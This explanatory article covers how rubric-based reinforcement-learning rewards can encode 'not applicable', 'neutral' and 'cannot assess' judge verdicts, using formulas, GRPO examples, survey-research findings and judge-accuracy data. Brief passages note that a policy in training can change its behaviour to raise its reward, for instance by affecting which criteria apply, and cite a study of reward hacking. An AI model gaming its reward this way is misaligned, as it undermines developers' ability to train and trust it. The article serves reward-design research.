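# How reward signals should encode "not applicable" and "neutral" judgments

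## What "not applicable" and "neutral" mean in a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model, called the policy, by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the scoring by checking the answer against a known result. Medical advice, essays and research summaries cannot be checked this way, so developers often score them against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, such as "states the correct dose" or "cites its sources accurately". A judge, usually another language model, gives a verdict on each criterion, and the verdicts combine into one number, the reward.

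A criterion does not always apply to the response being judged. An answer with no citations cannot be checked for "cites its sources accurately", but the reward calculation must still handle that criterion. A developer can score it as zero, a half or one, or leave it out. The right choice depends on whether the answer failed to do something it should have done, did it moderately well, or did not need to do it.

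### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a formula that later systems share or vary. Each prompt comes with *k* criteria. Criterion *j* has a weight *w<sub>j</sub>* and a verdict *c<sub>j</sub>*, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

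Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weighting. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The rubric has three criteria: the answer states the daily limit correctly (1.0), warns that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol (0.7), and cites its sources accurately (0.3). An answer that gives the limit and the warning but cites nothing earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85, if the judge enters a zero for the citations.

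That zero is a decision, though the formula doesn't show it as one. The verdict can only be 0 or 1. Gunjal and colleagues note that the formula also works with continuous scores, which would allow an intermediate verdict but still not a verdict of "not applicable". They also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, and it gave their strongest results overall. In that version, the judge decides how to treat a criterion that does not apply, and the rating doesn't reveal what it decided.

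According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), adding up points for satisfied criteria was still a common approach in September 2026. One of the paper's objections is that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same reward. In the paracetamol rubric, an answer with only the right limit scores 0.5, and so does an answer with the wrong limit, the warning and a good citation. Similarly, if a "not applicable" enters the sum as a zero, the total doesn't distinguish it from a failure.

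### From a reward to a policy update

Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely available implementation, gives the steps. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a reward. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation:

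$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is the advantage of response *i*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Some developers skip the division because it can bias training according to question difficulty. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, but four are enough to see the effect.

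| Answer | What it contains | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limit and warning, no citations | 0.85 | +0.53 |
| B | Limit, warning and accurate citations | 1.00 | +1.31 |
| C | Limit only | 0.50 | −1.31 |
| D | Limit and accurate citations, no warning | 0.65 | −0.53 |

The mean reward is 0.75, so training reinforces A and B and discourages C and D. If the judge wrongly credits D with the warning, D's reward rises to 1.00 and its advantage turns positive. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports that one such error can reverse the sign of an advantage in actual training groups. One wrong value for a criterion that does not apply can also reverse the sign.

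Only differences within the group matter, because a criterion that adds the same amount to all four rewards also adds that amount to the mean, which is then subtracted. When every sampled response already satisfies a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) splits that criterion into finer ones that separate the responses again.

### Four verdicts that look alike

An answer without full marks on "cites its sources accurately" may be in any of four situations.

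| Verdict | When it is right | The paracetamol answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet | The criterion applies and the response falls short | The patient asked for sources and the answer gives none |
| Neutral | The criterion applies and the response falls in the middle of its scale | The patient asked for sources; one citation is correct and another has the wrong year |
| Cannot assess | The criterion applies but the judge lacks the evidence | The patient asked for sources and the answer cites a hospital guideline that the judge cannot open |
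| Not applicable | The criterion poses no question about this response | The patient asked only for the dose and the answer cites nothing |

The answers in the first and last rows can be identical, in which case only the patient's request distinguishes them. A judge that sees just the response and the criterion can't tell an omission from a complete answer.

Judge instructions rarely keep all four apart, and they merge them at different points on the scale, most often at the midpoint. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, a score of 0.5 means that the document partially meets the criterion. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), one judge rates whole responses from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent", with 3 labeled "neutral". In *NoveltyScope* (2026), a system that rates the novelty of scientific papers, one prompt tells the model to prefer 3 when the evidence is mixed,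 while another forbids 3 as a "safe default". A middle score can therefore mean partly finished work, middling quality or a judge that could not decide. If "not applicable" gets the same score, nobody can distinguish it from these afterwards.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) instead treats anything short of a clear pass as a failure. Its judge must answer "No" when the response misses the criterion or satisfies it only in part, when the evidence is insufficient, and when the judge is unsure. This gives clean binary data but counts the judge's uncertainty against the policy.

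A third option helps less than one might hope when it means "cannot assess" rather than "not applicable". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers judges "met", "unmet" and a "cannot assess" option for "insufficient evidence to determine either way". It defines "unmet" as the thing described not being present in the submission, so on a criterion about citations, "unmet" is literally true of any answer without them, whatever the patient asked. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in the open-source grading framework *Autorubric*, have a "not applicable" option for multiple-choice criteria, but the default instructions also reserve it for questions the judge cannot answer, for instance because an attachment is missing. However, their test set includes a criterion on specificity that uses "N/A" for definitional or philosophical questions, which do not call for concrete recommendations.

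Judges can also give the top score when the required content is absent. Fan and Yoon had a model delete everything that satisfied a given criterion from 1,000 responses, leaving the generic statements in place, and then had two judges score them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the response got credit even though it only said that guidelines differ between regions.

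### What silence means

The wording of a criterion partly determines whether a response with missing content meets it. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the judge sorts criteria into presence-based and absence-based before looking at the response. A presence-based criterion requires something, so missing content means "not met". An absence-based criterion forbids or limits something, so a response can meet it by leaving things out. An answer without citations therefore passes "Contains no inaccurate citations", which is absence-based, but fails "Cites its sources accurately", which is most naturally read as presence-based.

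*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which a response fails if it omits the required content. Penalizing the omission is sensible when the rubric's author wrote the criterion for that prompt, but harsh when the criterion came from a general list and nobody checked whether the prompt called for it.

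Repeated failures don't prove that a criterion is inapplicable, either. *RuACT* describes criteria that ordinary responses almost never satisfy. A fixed copy of the model Qwen3-4B met them 1.13% of the time, and 91.25% of the time once the prompt stated the criterion. The model could meet the criteria but rarely did so without being told to, so someone looking only at the scores might have wrongly judged them inapplicable.

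### Ways to encode "not applicable"

Once a judge has marked a criterion "not applicable", the developer has a few options.

- Fixed fill puts a set number in place of the verdict: the fail mark, the midpoint or the full mark.
- Masking without rescaling leaves the criterion out of the sum for that one response but still divides by the full weight. On a scale from 0 to 1 this gives the same reward as filling in the fail mark.
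- Masking with rescaling leaves the criterion out of the sum and also takes its weight out of the divisor, so the response can still reach full marks.
- Dropping removes the criterion for every response to the prompt, or discards the whole example.

In symbols, let *a<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if criterion *j* applies to the response and 0 if it does not. Masking with rescaling then gives

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}$$

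which has no value when nothing applies. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores this way with equal weights: if *n* criteria apply, each is worth 100/*n* points. One response had seven applicable criteria, of which it met one, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.71. On some of its dimensions that rubric also gives an omission 0 and an error −0.5, a distinction that suits citations well, since an invented reference does more harm than a missing one.

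Both forms of dropping appear in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries Google shows above search results for medical questions. The researchers removed 14 summaries that had no criteria on accuracy or completeness. In a separate analysis, they removed every criterion about seeking care from both the points earned and the points available, then excluded 247 summaries that had no accuracy or completeness criteria left.

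Developers can apply the same encodings to "cannot assess", and Rao and Callison-Burch's framework masks and rescales such criteria by default. Unlike "not applicable", however, "cannot assess" can become a score given better evidence.

### Who decides whether a criterion applies

Applicability can be prompt-level, meaning that it depends on the prompt alone. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, so a criterion applies or does not apply to a prompt before anyone looks at a response. A small change in the prompt can alter applicability. Fan and Yoon pair each medical prompt with a copy that differs in one relevant fact, such as an age of 60 instead of 40, and label each criterion according to whether the change affects its target, its weight or its applicability.

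Reusable rubrics often include criteria that don't apply to a given prompt. Roy and colleagues found that between 3% and 82% of a rubric's criteria applied to the average prompt in one public dataset, depending on how the rubric was made. For their own list of 20 criteria the share was 58%, which leaves eight or nine criteria per prompt that don't apply but still have to be encoded. Writing only criteria that always apply is a poor solution. The rubric with the 82% figure applied slightly more often to prompts from a different dataset than to prompts from its own, which suggests its criteria were too general to capture much. Gunjal and colleagues also found that using one generic list for all prompts trained a worse policy than using rubrics written for each prompt.

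A rubric written for each prompt can leave out criteria that the prompt does not call for, but it does not remove response-level applicability, where whether a criterion applies depends on what the response says. If "cites its sources accurately" is read as "if the response cites sources, the citations are accurate", it applies to answers B and D above but not to A and C, although all four answer the same patient. Masking and rescaling then raises A's score from 0.85 to 1.00, equal to that of B, which does cite sources. The trainer therefore compares responses that the judge scored on different criteria, and the policy affects which criteria apply by citing sources or not.

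The citation example also shows that the prompt alone cannot always determine whether a criterion applies, though such a rule would be simpler. Suppose the patient asks only for the dose and the answer adds a reference to a study that does not exist. If applicability depends only on the prompt, the citation criterion does not apply and the fabrication goes unpenalized. To penalize it, applicability has to depend on the response as well.

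## Getting judges to mark "not applicable" separately from "neutral"

Judges have to distinguish "not applicable" from "neutral" when they score, because no later formula can recover what an ambiguous middle score meant. The options on the form and their wording therefore matter a lot. Survey researchers have studied this problem in people since at least the 1960s, and their results are a useful but limited guide to model judges.

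### What people do without an N/A option

The most direct experiment used a personality test. The researchers recruited 130 undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest, and 118 completed both sessions, which were a week apart. In each session, the students rated the same 100 statements about themselves from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. In one session, the form added a sixth option, "N/A (not sure/not applicable)". The researchers varied which version students saw first. They had also rewritten 25 of the statements with less common verbs, to see whether harder wording drew more N/A answers.

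Where a student had chosen N/A on one form, the researchers looked up the same student's answer to the same statement on the form without that option. The student had marked the midpoint in 108 cases and left the statement blank in only 8. Students who would have chosen N/A mostly chose the midpoint when they couldn't, and the completed form didn't distinguish these answers from neutral ones.

Offering N/A had no clear effect on the scores. N/A made up only 1% of answers, although 32 of the 118 students used it at least once. The researchers had expected the form without N/A to give less varied scores that matched the students' overall ratings of their own personality less well, but neither prediction held. Internal consistency, which measures how closely answers to the statements on one scale agree with each other, differed by at most 0.02 between the forms. The form without N/A matched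 the self-ratings slightly better in nine of ten comparisons, though no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

So on a long scale where few statements are inapplicable, pushing people to the midpoint does little harm. But rubrics are usually short and include some criteria that don't apply. Each trait in the experiment had 20 statements, so moving one answer from the end of the scale to the middle shifts the trait score by a fortieth of its range. On a rubric with three equally weighted criteria, the same move shifts the reward by a sixth of its range. Inapplicable criteria are also more common in rubrics. Eight or nine of the 20 criteria that Roy and colleagues wrote did not apply to the average prompt, compared with 1% of statements in the experiment. The experiment's researchers thought this low rate might explain their null result, and they still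 recommended an N/A option. The participants also weren't changing their personalities to raise their scores, whereas a policy in training would change its behavior to raise its reward.

Another limit of the experiment is that its extra option merged "not sure" with "not applicable". Of the 25 statements that drew an N/A, 19 used the less common verbs, so many of these students probably didn't know the word, which in reward terms is "cannot assess". The experiment is good evidence that people who can't answer a question choose the middle of the scale, but weaker evidence about people to whom the question doesn't apply.

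### Whether the midpoint works as a midpoint

In a larger experiment, Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, randomly assigned students at an Austrian university to four versions of a satisfaction survey, with or without a midpoint and with or without a "don't know" option. The survey had 20 items, and 1,282 students finished it. Students with a midpoint but no "don't know" option chose the midpoint 7.09 times on average, compared with 3.95 times for students who had both. But students with a "don't know" option chose it about six times whether or not they also had a midpoint.

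So many midpoint answers came from people who didn't know, and few "don't know" answers came from people with a moderate view. The drop was also larger among students who had not voted in student elections and presumably knew less about student politics. Survey researchers call people who choose the middle to avoid admitting ignorance "face-saving don't knowers".

One can also check whether a middle category behaves like a middle. The Rasch rating scale model, a standard tool for this, places people and statements on one scale:

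$$\log\frac{P_{nik}}{P_{ni(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - F_k$$

Here *P<sub>nik</sub>* is the probability that person *n* gives answer *k* to statement *i*, *B<sub>n</sub>* is how much of the trait the person has, and *D<sub>i</sub>* is how hard the statement is to endorse. The threshold *F<sub>k</sub>* is the point where answer *k* becomes as likely as the answer below it. On a five-point scale, the threshold between 2 and 3 should come before the one between 3 and 4. If they are reversed, 3 is never the most likely answer. People below the 2–3 threshold are more likely to choose 2 than 3, people above the 3–4 threshold are more likely to choose 4 than 3, and everyone is in at least one of these groups.

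The paper on the personality experiment fitted this model to responses from 21,588 people who had taken an online test. The thresholds were the wrong way round in 19 of 30 subscales, even though the midpoint had a properly neutral label, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The paper adds that this might only reflect how rarely people chose the midpoint.

Bradley, Peabody and colleagues (2015), in *Rating Scales in Survey Research*, ran a similar analysis on a scale where 3 meant "not sure". Their data came from 1,595 first-year students rating 13 statements about academic readiness. Each answer was the most likely one in some range of scores only after the researchers recoded "not sure" as missing. Their conclusion that a neutral middle category distorts the data too much for meaningful measurement goes further than their evidence. As they point out, "not sure" isn't a neutral position, so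 the analysis is little evidence about scales whose midpoint is neutral. The students who chose "not sure" also scored, on average, between those who disagreed and those who agreed. A safer conclusion is that "not sure" shouldn't be the midpoint of a scale.

Whether to offer a neutral category remains an open question in survey research. In the RAND working paper *Examining the Inclusion of Neutral Response Categories*, Mariano, Phillips and colleagues (2024) described the choice as "not well informed" and used a randomized survey of teachers to examine how people use the option and how its presence might change a survey's conclusions.

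### The case against an escape option

Some survey researchers argue against offering a "don't know" option to people who would otherwise hide at the midpoint of the scale. According to Wetzelhütter's summary, Krosnick and Fabrigar (1997) argued that people choose "don't know" for several reasons besides not knowing. They may have mixed feelings, hold a neutral view that the form has no place for, not understand the question, or be unsure what the scale points mean. They may also be satisficing, which means settling for an easy answer that is good enough. Krosnick and Fabrigar concluded that leaving out the option would bring in more real attitudes than false ones.

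Wetzelhütter's results give them some support. When "don't know" was added to a form with a midpoint, students chose it about six times on average, but midpoint answers fell by only about three. The other three "don't know" answers must have replaced blanks and ordinary points on the scale. Some of those students might have had a view to report. On two of her three sets of items, adding the option hardly changed the spread of the remaining answers, and Wetzelhütter takes this to mean that the students who chose "don't know" could probably have formed an opinion if pressed.

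A model judge can also avoid a hard criterion by marking it as impossible to judge. This is mainly a problem with "cannot assess", because whether a criterion applies is often a matter of fact. The patient either asked for sources or did not, and a judge that marks "not applicable" can be asked to point to the words that settle it. It makes sense to be strict about "cannot assess" and still offer "not applicable" as a separate option. If one option covers both, any warning against overusing it also discourages legitimate answers.

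### Where a forced answer ends up

Model judges seem to choose the middle option less often than humans do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a set of chatbot replies rated "No", "Somewhat" or "Yes" on each criterion. Human raters chose "Somewhat" for 26.5% of their ratings, while the three language-model judges chose it for between 10.3% and 24.6%. The models had instructions not to pick a middle option out of uncertainty, which may partly explain the difference.

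Rao and Callison-Burch found the same tendency in CHARM-100, their test set of 100 short chatbot conversations. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, rated all 21 scored responses labeled "moderately specific" as "very specific". A judge that gives few midpoint ratings may therefore still have trouble with inapplicable criteria, because its forced answers may be at the ends of the scale.

Human annotators who can't mark a criterion "not applicable" can end up giving the top score instead, if the scale's wording allows it. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, annotators rated chatbot replies with no way to abstain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a classifier called Jev, which did have an N/A option, used it on eight of those replies when rating correctness. Most contained little that anybody could check, such as a list of wacky superpowers, some emotional support, or a "You're welcome!"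 The human annotators had given six of the eight the top mark. That mark means that the reply includes all pertinent facts and contains no errors, which is trivially true of a reply without any facts.

When judges have no N/A option, they tend to score a criterion that doesn't apply in the middle if the midpoint reads "neither agree nor disagree", and at the top if the scale rewards the absence of errors. If the criterion demands something, like "cites its sources accurately", they would probably score it at the bottom. A developer who omits the N/A option therefore still fills in a fixed value for "not applicable", but the wording of the scale determines that value, which can differ from one criterion to the next.

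### How well model judges recognize "not applicable"

CHARM-100 directly measures how a judge uses N/A through its specificity criterion, the one with an N/A option. Nine of the 100 conversations are labeled N/A, and the judge chose N/A for 16.

| | Judge: N/A | Judge: applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label: N/A | 6 | 3 |
| Reference label: applies | 10 | 81 |

The judge agreed with the labels on whether the criterion applied in 87% of cases. That sounds decent until one notices that a judge that never said N/A would have scored 91%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.16 × 0.09 + 0.84 × 0.91, or about 0.78:

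$$\kappa = \frac{0.87 - 0.779}{1 - 0.779} \approx 0.41$$

Ten of the 16 N/A verdicts were wrong, and in each case the framework would by default leave out a criterion that should have counted. Another three responses got a specificity score they should not have had. In all, 13 of the 100 responses were scored on the wrong set of criteria.

The labels deserve some caution because a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, and deliberately included borderline N/A cases. A second round of annotation covered half the set and agreed with the first on all three N/A cases in that half. This is reassuring, but three cases is a very small sample.

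The framework's current default prompt reserves N/A for questions the judge cannot answer, which would be a problem for anyone using it to detect inapplicable criteria. It can't explain these errors in the CHARM-100 run, though, because that run used an earlier version of the framework.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has a more natural example, with N/A answers from people. In the FED-Dialogue data, crowd workers rated conversations, most of them with chatbots, on criteria including "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes." This criterion doesn't apply when the system makes no errors. Of its 125 ratings in the sample, 29 were N/A, most with a note that the system had made no error.

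All the judges abstained often on this criterion and seldom on anything else. Jev, for instance, abstained on 28 of the 3,414 verdicts it gave on graded scales, and 17 of those were among the 25 error-recovery verdicts. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, abstained on 18 of the 25, and the three language-model judges on 11, 14 and 20. Jev's abstentions also followed the human ones:

| Raters who answered N/A | Conversations | Jev abstained |
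|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| One | 8 | 7 |
| Two or more | 7 | 7 |

This is encouraging, because nobody had told the judges which criterion was conditional. But Jev used N/A more often than the raters did. At most seven conversations can have had a majority of N/A ratings, so at least ten of Jev's 17 abstentions disagreed with most of the raters. Some of those raters may have given a flawless conversation a "Yes" where N/A would have been more exact. The benchmark can't show whether they did, because it averages only the numeric ratings, and it labels 14 of the 17 conversations "Yes".

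Jev answered "No" for the other eight conversations and was wrong every time. The Decider did the same on its remaining seven. The paper's explanation is that the raters who gave a number had probably seen an error and were rating the recovery from it. The criterion doesn't state that it applies only after an error. If this is right, telling a judge when the criterion applies could be enough to improve its answers.

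The wording of the option may matter too. On the graded criteria, the extra option read "Cannot assess / not applicable", and judges used it. On the pass-or-fail criteria, it read "cannot assess" and was marked "use rarely", and no judge chose it in 1,225 opportunities. The two groups of criteria differed in other ways, so the paper doesn't attribute the difference in use to wording alone. But the language-model judges had instructions to reserve N/A for inaccessible or garbled content and still used it for error-free conversations, so they seem to have followed the option's label instead of the instructions.

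An N/A option only helps if the judge notices that something is missing. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested this with judges that score answers to questions about images. They damaged the judge's evidence, for example by replacing the image with a black square or an unrelated image, and measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. They repeated the test with three judges that could answer N/A when the evidence was insufficient or contradictory.

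| Judge | Samples excluded through N/A | Fall in score when evidence was removed: no N/A option | With N/A option, abstentions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17.2% | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.1% | 37.7% | 17.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 6.5% | 30.8% | 17.6% |

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the overall benchmark scores barely changed, which supports their claim that the original test was fair. The last two columns matter more for rubric design. Excluding abstentions, the judges lowered their scores even less than before, probably because they had abstained in cases where they had already detected a problem. In the remaining cases, they had detected nothing and scored the answer almost as usual.

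These are not strong judges by current standards. In the main test, which had no N/A option, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% of the possible amount when the image was black, while GPT-5 mini's fell by 11%. A better judge might therefore also abstain more sensibly. The test also covers only "cannot assess", because the question still applies when the image is black and would have an answer if the judge could see the picture.

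### A two-question form

These findings suggest asking judges first whether the criterion applies and then, if it does, how well the response meets it. Judges could answer "not applicable" only to the first question, and "neutral" and "cannot assess" would be possible answers to the second. None of the researchers above tested this form as a whole, so the case for it rests on their separate findings.

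The first question needs a condition that the rubric's author has written down. For the citation criterion it could be: "The user asked for sources, or the response cites at least one." A judge instruction might then read:

> You will see a user's request, a response, one criterion and the condition under which it applies.
>
> **Question 1. Does the criterion apply?** Look only at the condition. Answer YES or NO and give the reason, quoting the request or the response where you can. A criterion still applies if the response is poor, if it leaves out something the user asked for, or if the verdict is difficult. If you are unsure, answer YES. If you answer NO, stop here.
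>
> **Question 2. How well does the response meet the criterion?** Choose one:
>
> - NOT MET: the response has no accurate citations.
> - PARTLY MET: some citations are accurate and others are not.
> - MET: every citation is accurate.
> - CANNOT ASSESS: you lack the evidence you need. Say what is missing.
>
> Do not choose PARTLY MET because you are unsure.

Applied to the paracetamol question, the form gives these results:

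| Request and answer | Applies? | How well met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only for the dose; no citations | No | – |
| Asked only for the dose; cites a study that does not exist | Yes | Not met |
| Asked for sources; no citations | Yes | Not met |
| Asked for sources; one citation correct, one with the wrong year | Yes | Partly met |
| Asked for sources; cites a guideline the judge cannot open | Yes | Cannot assess |

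Because the condition covers both the request and the response, the form separates the two answers without citations and still penalizes the invented study.

Some of the wording comes from the evidence. The instruction "If you are unsure, answer YES" is there because the CHARM-100 judge wrongly said N/A ten times and missed it three times. The judge must give a reason because we know what the FED raters' N/A answers meant only from their notes. "Partly met" is defined by something visible in the response, which makes it harder to use when the judge is merely unsure. Defaulting to YES means some inapplicable criteria will be scored. A developer who finds many of these should make the condition clearer before loosening the instruction.

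Before using the form in training, a developer should test it against human labels. Agreement between two model judges is a poor substitute. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. These checks cover the main ways the form could fail:

- **Count both kinds of error for each criterion.** *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends separate false-accept and false-reject rates for each checklist line, since one reliability figure for the whole rubric hides where a judge goes wrong and in which direction. For applicability, the equivalents are false N/As and missed N/As. In CHARM-100 they were 10 of 91 and 3 of 9.
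- **Include enough inapplicable cases.** With only nine, the 95% interval for that miss rate runs from about 12% to 65%. With ninety cases and the same rate, it would run from about 24% to 44%. Inapplicable cases can be rare in a random sample, so the developer may have to collect them deliberately.
- **Make a response worse and see which answer changes.** If the user asked for sources and the developer deletes them all, the verdict should go from "met" to "not met". If it goes to "not applicable", the judge is excusing an omission.
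- **Run the judge again without Question 1.** This is the personality experiment with a model in place of the students. It shows where the judge puts inapplicable criteria when it has no other choice, and so which fill an older one-question form was using all along.
- **Reword the instruction and repeat the run.** In a spot check, one of the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items when asked the identical question twice. A developer needs that baseline before blaming a changed verdict on the new wording.

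## Computing the score when a criterion does not apply

A rubric with five equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, is enough to compare the ways of encoding "not applicable". Three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, all meet the same three of the first four criteria and fail the other. The fifth criterion does not apply to A, while B meets it and C fails it.

| Treatment of the fifth criterion | A | B | C | Ranking |
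|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail mark | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B first, A and C tied |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B, A, C |
| Full mark | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A and B tied, C last |
| Masking with rescaling | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B, A, C |
| Dropping it for all three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | All tied |

Suppose the fifth criterion is "cites its sources accurately", the user asked only for a dose, and C cites a study that does not exist. With the fail mark, a response with no citations gets the same score as one that invented a citation. Dropping the criterion has the same flaw, because C's invented citation does not lower its score. It is less clear whether B should beat A. If the user had no use for citations, a tie is defensible, and giving the full mark produces one. This makes the criterion a penalty for bad citations, which can be sensible if the developer chose it on purpose.

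### How large the error is

Let *p* be the share of the total weight on criteria that do not apply, *s* the weighted average on the remaining criteria, and *v* the fill value. The score with a fixed fill is

$$r = (1-p)s + pv$$

If the applicable criteria are all there is to judge, *s* is the right score, and the error is

$$r - s = p(v - s)$$

For response A, *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.75, so giving the inapplicable criterion a fail mark lowers the score by 0.15, giving it the midpoint lowers the score by 0.05, and giving it the full mark raises the score by 0.05. The midpoint lowers the score of any response that averages above 0.5 on the applicable criteria and raises the score of any that averages below it. A response that meets all four applicable criteria gets 0.90 instead of 1, and one that meets none gets 0.10 instead of 0. The effect grows with *p*. On the average prompt, 42% of the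 criteria in Roy and colleagues' list did not apply. With equal weights, the midpoint would then keep all scores between 0.21 and 0.79.

This squeeze doesn't change the ranking of responses to a prompt when applicability is prompt-level, because *p* is then the same for every response and each score goes through the same linear formula. With response-level applicability, *p* varies, and equally good responses can get different scores. With midpoint scoring, a flawless response earns 1.00 if all five criteria apply and 0.90 if only four do. Comparisons between prompts have this problem even when applicability is prompt-level, so a benchmark average that uses the midpoint partly reflects how many criteria applied to its prompts.

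Rescaling removes the error by setting *v* equal to *s*, so A gets its own average, 0.75, on the fifth criterion. Health researchers call this proration. It is harmless if the criterion truly does not apply. If the criterion does apply, but the judge couldn't assess it or wrongly marked it "not applicable", rescaling is off by *p*(*s* − *x*), where *x* is the response's true value on that criterion. In CHARM-100, the chatbot test set by Rao and Callison-Burch, specificity has 6 of the 43 weight points. If a very vague response averages 0.80 on the other criteria, mistakenly marking specificity "not applicable" raises its score from 0.69 to 0.80.

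The value used in place of a missing score can also come from the other responses. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes a training method that standardizes the valid scores on each criterion separately, much as GRPO does with whole rewards. Responses without a valid score get a zero, and the criterion's weight does not pass to other criteria. Because the standardized scores are centered, this zero represents the average of the valid scores, not a fail. In the example, B and C average 0.5 on the fifth criterion, so A would count as 0.5. If nine out of ten other responses had met it, A would count as 0.9. The method ignores a criterion unless at least six responses, or three quarters of the group, have valid scores on it.

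### Why rescaled scores are noisier

Rescaling gives each remaining verdict more influence, including the wrong ones. If the judge's errors are independent and each verdict has error variance σ², the variance of the rescaled score is

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j^2}{\left(\sum_j a_j w_j\right)^2}$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is again 1 for criteria that apply and 0 for the rest. With *m* equally weighted criteria this is σ²/*m*. Suppose the judge gets one binary verdict in five wrong, which makes σ equal to 0.4, and the full rubric has five criteria.

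| Criteria that apply | Shift in rescaled score from one wrong verdict | Standard deviation, rescaled | Standard deviation, midpoint fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Filling in the midpoint shrinks real differences by the same factor as the noise, so the last column is not a reason to prefer it. With one applicable criterion, a response that meets it gets 0.60 and one that fails it gets 0.40. Rescaling causes problems when responses with many applicable criteria are compared with responses that have few. The highest and lowest scores in a group will then often belong to responses that the judge scored on only one or two criteria, because those scores vary most.

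*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* has 4,753 criteria on the quality of clinical decisions for 941 cases. That is about five per case, so each is worth around 20 points out of 100. On these criteria, the model judge agreed with a clinical expert 76.3% of the time, so they disagreed on roughly one criterion per case. Some of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity, since the experts agreed with one another only 77.6% of the time.

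Rescaling also shifts weight between topics. If a citation criterion drops out, the criteria on medical accuracy and tone count for a little more. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, limits this by fixing the weight of each category. Of its 129 criteria, 36 are conditional, and these carry 23% of the weight when everything applies. When one does not apply to a task, its weight goes only to the other criteria in the same category. This adds noise within the category. If two citation criteria share a category worth 20% of the score and one drops out, the other goes from 10% to 20%. Rescaling over the whole rubric would have raised it only to about 11%.

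### Penalties and empty denominators

Many rubrics also contain penalties, which are criteria with negative weights that describe something a response should not do. The usual formula adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning with weights from −10 to 10, scores responses this way. Rao and Callison-Burch use the same formula but clip each score to between 0 and 1.

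The framework has four strategies for a criterion the judge cannot assess, and it uses the same strategies for "not applicable" options. The table applies each strategy to a response that meets three of four positive criteria and has no verdict on a fifth, with all weights equal in size.

| Strategy | Treatment | Fifth criterion is positive | Fifth criterion is a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIP (default) | Leaves it out of both sums | 0.75 | 0.75 |
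| ZERO | Counts it as unmet | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| PARTIAL | Gives it a set value, here 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FAIL | Assumes the worst case | 0.60 | 0.50 |

ZERO and FAIL differ only for penalties. ZERO scores the response as if it did not make the error, and FAIL scores it as if it did. For a penalty, ZERO also gives the same result as SKIP, because penalties are never part of the divisor. FAIL can be a reasonable precaution when the judge lacks evidence about a dangerous error. It makes no sense for "not applicable", since it would penalize a response without citations for inventing them. Because one setting covers both verdicts, a developer who wants to use FAIL only when evidence is missing has to separate the verdicts before this step.

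Masking positive criteria increases the effect of each penalty. A penalty of −1 lowers the score by 0.20 when five positive criteria with a weight of 1 apply, by 0.50 when two apply and by 1.00 when only one does. Cutting off the score at zero hides this effect and gives bad and terrible responses the same score. Dividing penalties by the total weight of all positive criteria, including those that don't apply, would keep each penalty's effect constant.

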